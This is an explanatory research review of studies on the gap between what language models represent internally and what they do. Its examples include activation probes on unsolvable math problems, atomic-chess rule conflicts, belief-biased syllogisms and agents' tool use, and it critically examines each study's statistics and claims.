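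Probe scores are easy to misread, too. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The paper treats the 53-point difference as a gap between what the model knows and what it does, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because only the detection rate depends on a threshold. If scores for hazardous and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 98.2% would also catch only 45% of hazards at a threshold that allowed a false alarm in just 1 of 1,000 harmless cases.

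### Atomic chess

In atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion. Under the rules in chessops, a software library for chess, the explosion destroys the capturing piece and everything on the surrounding squares except pawns, and a player whose king explodes loses at once. Taking an undefended rook with a queen is normally an excellent move, but in atomic chess the player also loses the queen.

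Co and Konuganti used atomic chess to test Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* and three companion papers for workshops at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. They chose 200 positions, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones, in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder under the atomic rules. The models chose moves in these positions under both sets of rules, and the researchers scored each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning.

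Even with the new rule written out in the prompt, the models' moves lost on average 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning chance under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. The models did use the written rule, since their play collapsed without it. More reasoning effort reduced the losses under atomic rules, but they remained larger than under ordinary rules.

Atomic chess may simply be harder for these models because a player has to keep track of the explosions. But the effect was visible only in positions that Co and Konuganti had selected for a conflict between the two sets of rules, so general difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The selection could still favour positions where any mistake does serious damage. A stricter control would use atomic positions where mistakes do just as much damage but the best move in ordinary chess is still good.

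The model's written reasoning contains the most direct evidence of a failure to act. In some cases, which Co and Konuganti call "unpropagated refutation", the model correctly worked out why a move was bad under the atomic rules and then played it. The model must have known the rule and been able to apply it to that move. Their analysis is qualitative, though, so it does not establish how often this happens. A player might also reasonably choose a move with a known drawback if every alternative looked worse. The clearest examples would be cases where the model concluded that a move would lose the game immediately and played it even though another move would not.

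In contrast to these results, frontier models in thinking mode solved nearly all the altered textbook physics problems. One possible reason for the difference is that a chess player compares many moves, so a refutation found early in the reasoning still has to influence a choice made much later.

### Reasoning models and unsolvable problems

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for recognition in models' output partway through their reasoning and in their activations. They tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on competition problems altered to have no solution. One original problem defines a ⊗ b as a²/b and asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)], which is −2/3. The altered version omits the definition, so the answer can't be determined. In the researchers' example of a failure, a model treats ⊗ as addition and answers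 0.

The models had instructions to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked necessary information, but they did so for only 18% to 52% of 1,000 unsolvable problems. For the rest, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning in these failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. Depending on the model, it said "I don't know" at some point in 53% to 85% of the problems where it had run out of tokens, and in 19% to 47% of those where it had invented an answer.

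These figures may partly reflect brief doubts. On average, only 10% to 28% of interruptions produced "I don't know" in the first group, and 6% to 37% in the second. A model with a 10% chance of answering this way at each of 20 interruptions would do so at least once 88% of the time.

The researchers also asked the models at these points to explain why the problem was unsolvable. Each model explained this correctly for at least 81% of the problems in both groups. But the models could infer from this request that a fault existed, so the result shows that they could identify the fault once they knew there was one, not that they had already noticed it.

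The probe avoids this difficulty because it asks the model nothing. It calculates:

probability that the problem is unsolvable = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is a list of activations from one layer of the model at one token, and θ is a list of weights. The product θ·x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The researchers fitted the weights to 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems, then averaged the probabilities over the tokens written so far. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 on new competition problems and 0.87 to 0.97 on school word problems from a different collection, so they had not merely learned a quirk of the first collection.

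The probes must also have detected many problems on which the models failed to abstain. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model, abstained on 16.9% of the unsolvable test problems. A probe that detected only those problems would have an F1 score of at most 0.29, but the actual probe scored 0.82.

It is less clear whether the probe adds anything to the written reasoning. If a model has just written that a definition is missing, its activations will carry information about that sentence. The probe's accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on, which could mean either that the probe was picking up such remarks or that the model was gradually working out the problem. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained only on the reasoning text would show how much the activations contribute.

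In the remedy, a program applies the probe after each stretch of reasoning. If the probe's probability is above a threshold, the program inserts a message and ends the reasoning. The message tells the model that the question may lack information and that it must not make assumptions.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before | After | Correct on solvable problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
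| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

Accuracy on solvable problems barely changed, so the intervention did not make the models abstain too readily. Each part of it helped on its own. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention rose to 50% with only the message and to 44% with only the early ending. The probe was also a better trigger than the model's own output. When the program instead waited for the model to write "I don't know" at an interruption, abstention reached only 42%.

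### A separate question about prior knowledge

A simpler remedy is to ask the model about the conflict before it starts the task. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on logical arguments whose conclusions contradict common knowledge, such as "All cats are dogs, so some cats are dogs." Across 11 models and six data sets, including the paper's own CounterLogic, accuracy on valid arguments averaged 72% when the conclusion was believable and 58% when it was not.

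In the new procedure, the model first answered only whether the conclusion was factually correct. It then answered a second message in the same conversation about whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The gap shrank from 14 points to 7, and overall accuracy rose by 4 points. Putting both questions into a single prompt gave no improvement. Joishy and colleagues think the separate step helps the model keep what it believes apart from what the premises imply.

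The improvement was uneven. In the published scores, the gap fell from 27 points to 11 on a set of syllogisms and from 18 to 1 on LogicBench. On the other four data sets, including CounterLogic, it changed by 1.3 points or less. Overall accuracy rose by 7 points for GPT-4o but by only 1 for o3-mini, and it did not improve for the other reasoning model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

Some of the improvement may come from models answering yes more readily. The gap is measured only on valid arguments, for which yes is always correct, but half of CounterLogic's arguments are invalid. The extra question raised accuracy on the benchmark's valid arguments by between 5 and 6 points but overall accuracy by only about 1, so accuracy on invalid arguments must have fallen by 3 or 4 points. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in criterion than in sensitivity.

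### Why a similar step hardly helped with formulas

Asking for a judgement first made almost no difference in the physics experiments by Ran and colleagues. One possible explanation is that the models had no replacement rule. A model that sets aside its knowledge of cats can continue with ordinary logic, which it already knows, but one that rejects a physics formula still has to find another.

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found a similar contrast in agents. Most wrong actions by the 18 systems it tested followed a correct reading of the situation. When the decisive facts were known, a program could correct the decision by combining the model's own answers about them. In open-ended tasks, the models failed to identify the next goal, and more facts did not help.

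The two preliminary questions also differ in difficulty. It is common knowledge that cats are not dogs, but the models in the physics experiment rejected the formula in advance for only 2% to 18% of the problems outside its range. Even if every rejection had led to a correct answer, accuracy could not have risen by more than 18 points.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a validity question to the handbook experiment, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash had to pick the right formula from a list. If the question was useless because the formula was missing, the question should help more once the formula is on the list.

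### Whether the model can use the signal

Information in a model's activations may play no part in its answer. To show that the information affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) did this with agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. The activation edits it tested gave only limited control over the agent's action, but when the researchers replaced the start of an agent's reasoning with text from another decision, the action followed the new text. *Interpretability without actionability* likewise found that methods based on activations could not correct the model's errors, despite the probe's high score.

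These results weaken the claim in the title of Liu and colleagues' study that models "err knowingly". In their remedy, a program reads the model's activations and gives the model a written warning that something may be missing. The program can clearly use the signal, whether or not the model could have used it unaided.

There is better evidence that models can learn to use their own judgements. Ahn and colleagues trained a Qwen model to decide whether a question was sound before answering it, using the model's own judgements and answers, without a stronger model to supply missing knowledge. After training, it answered far fewer faulty questions and largely kept its scores on standard reasoning tests.

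Thinking mode may have a similar effect without special training. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) asked models whether a task needed an external tool and observed whether they used one. It then compared how often a model judged correctly but acted wrongly with how often it judged wrongly but acted correctly. The first kind of mismatch exceeded the second by 42.6 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B without thinking mode, and by 2.0 for the version with it. Every task in this comparison needed a tool, so the result does not show whether the thinking version would also use tools unnecessarily. A difference near zero can also occur when both kinds of mismatch are common and cancel out. Still, the result fits the grid-world experiment, because a model that reasons in writing can put its judgement into the text that guides its next action.
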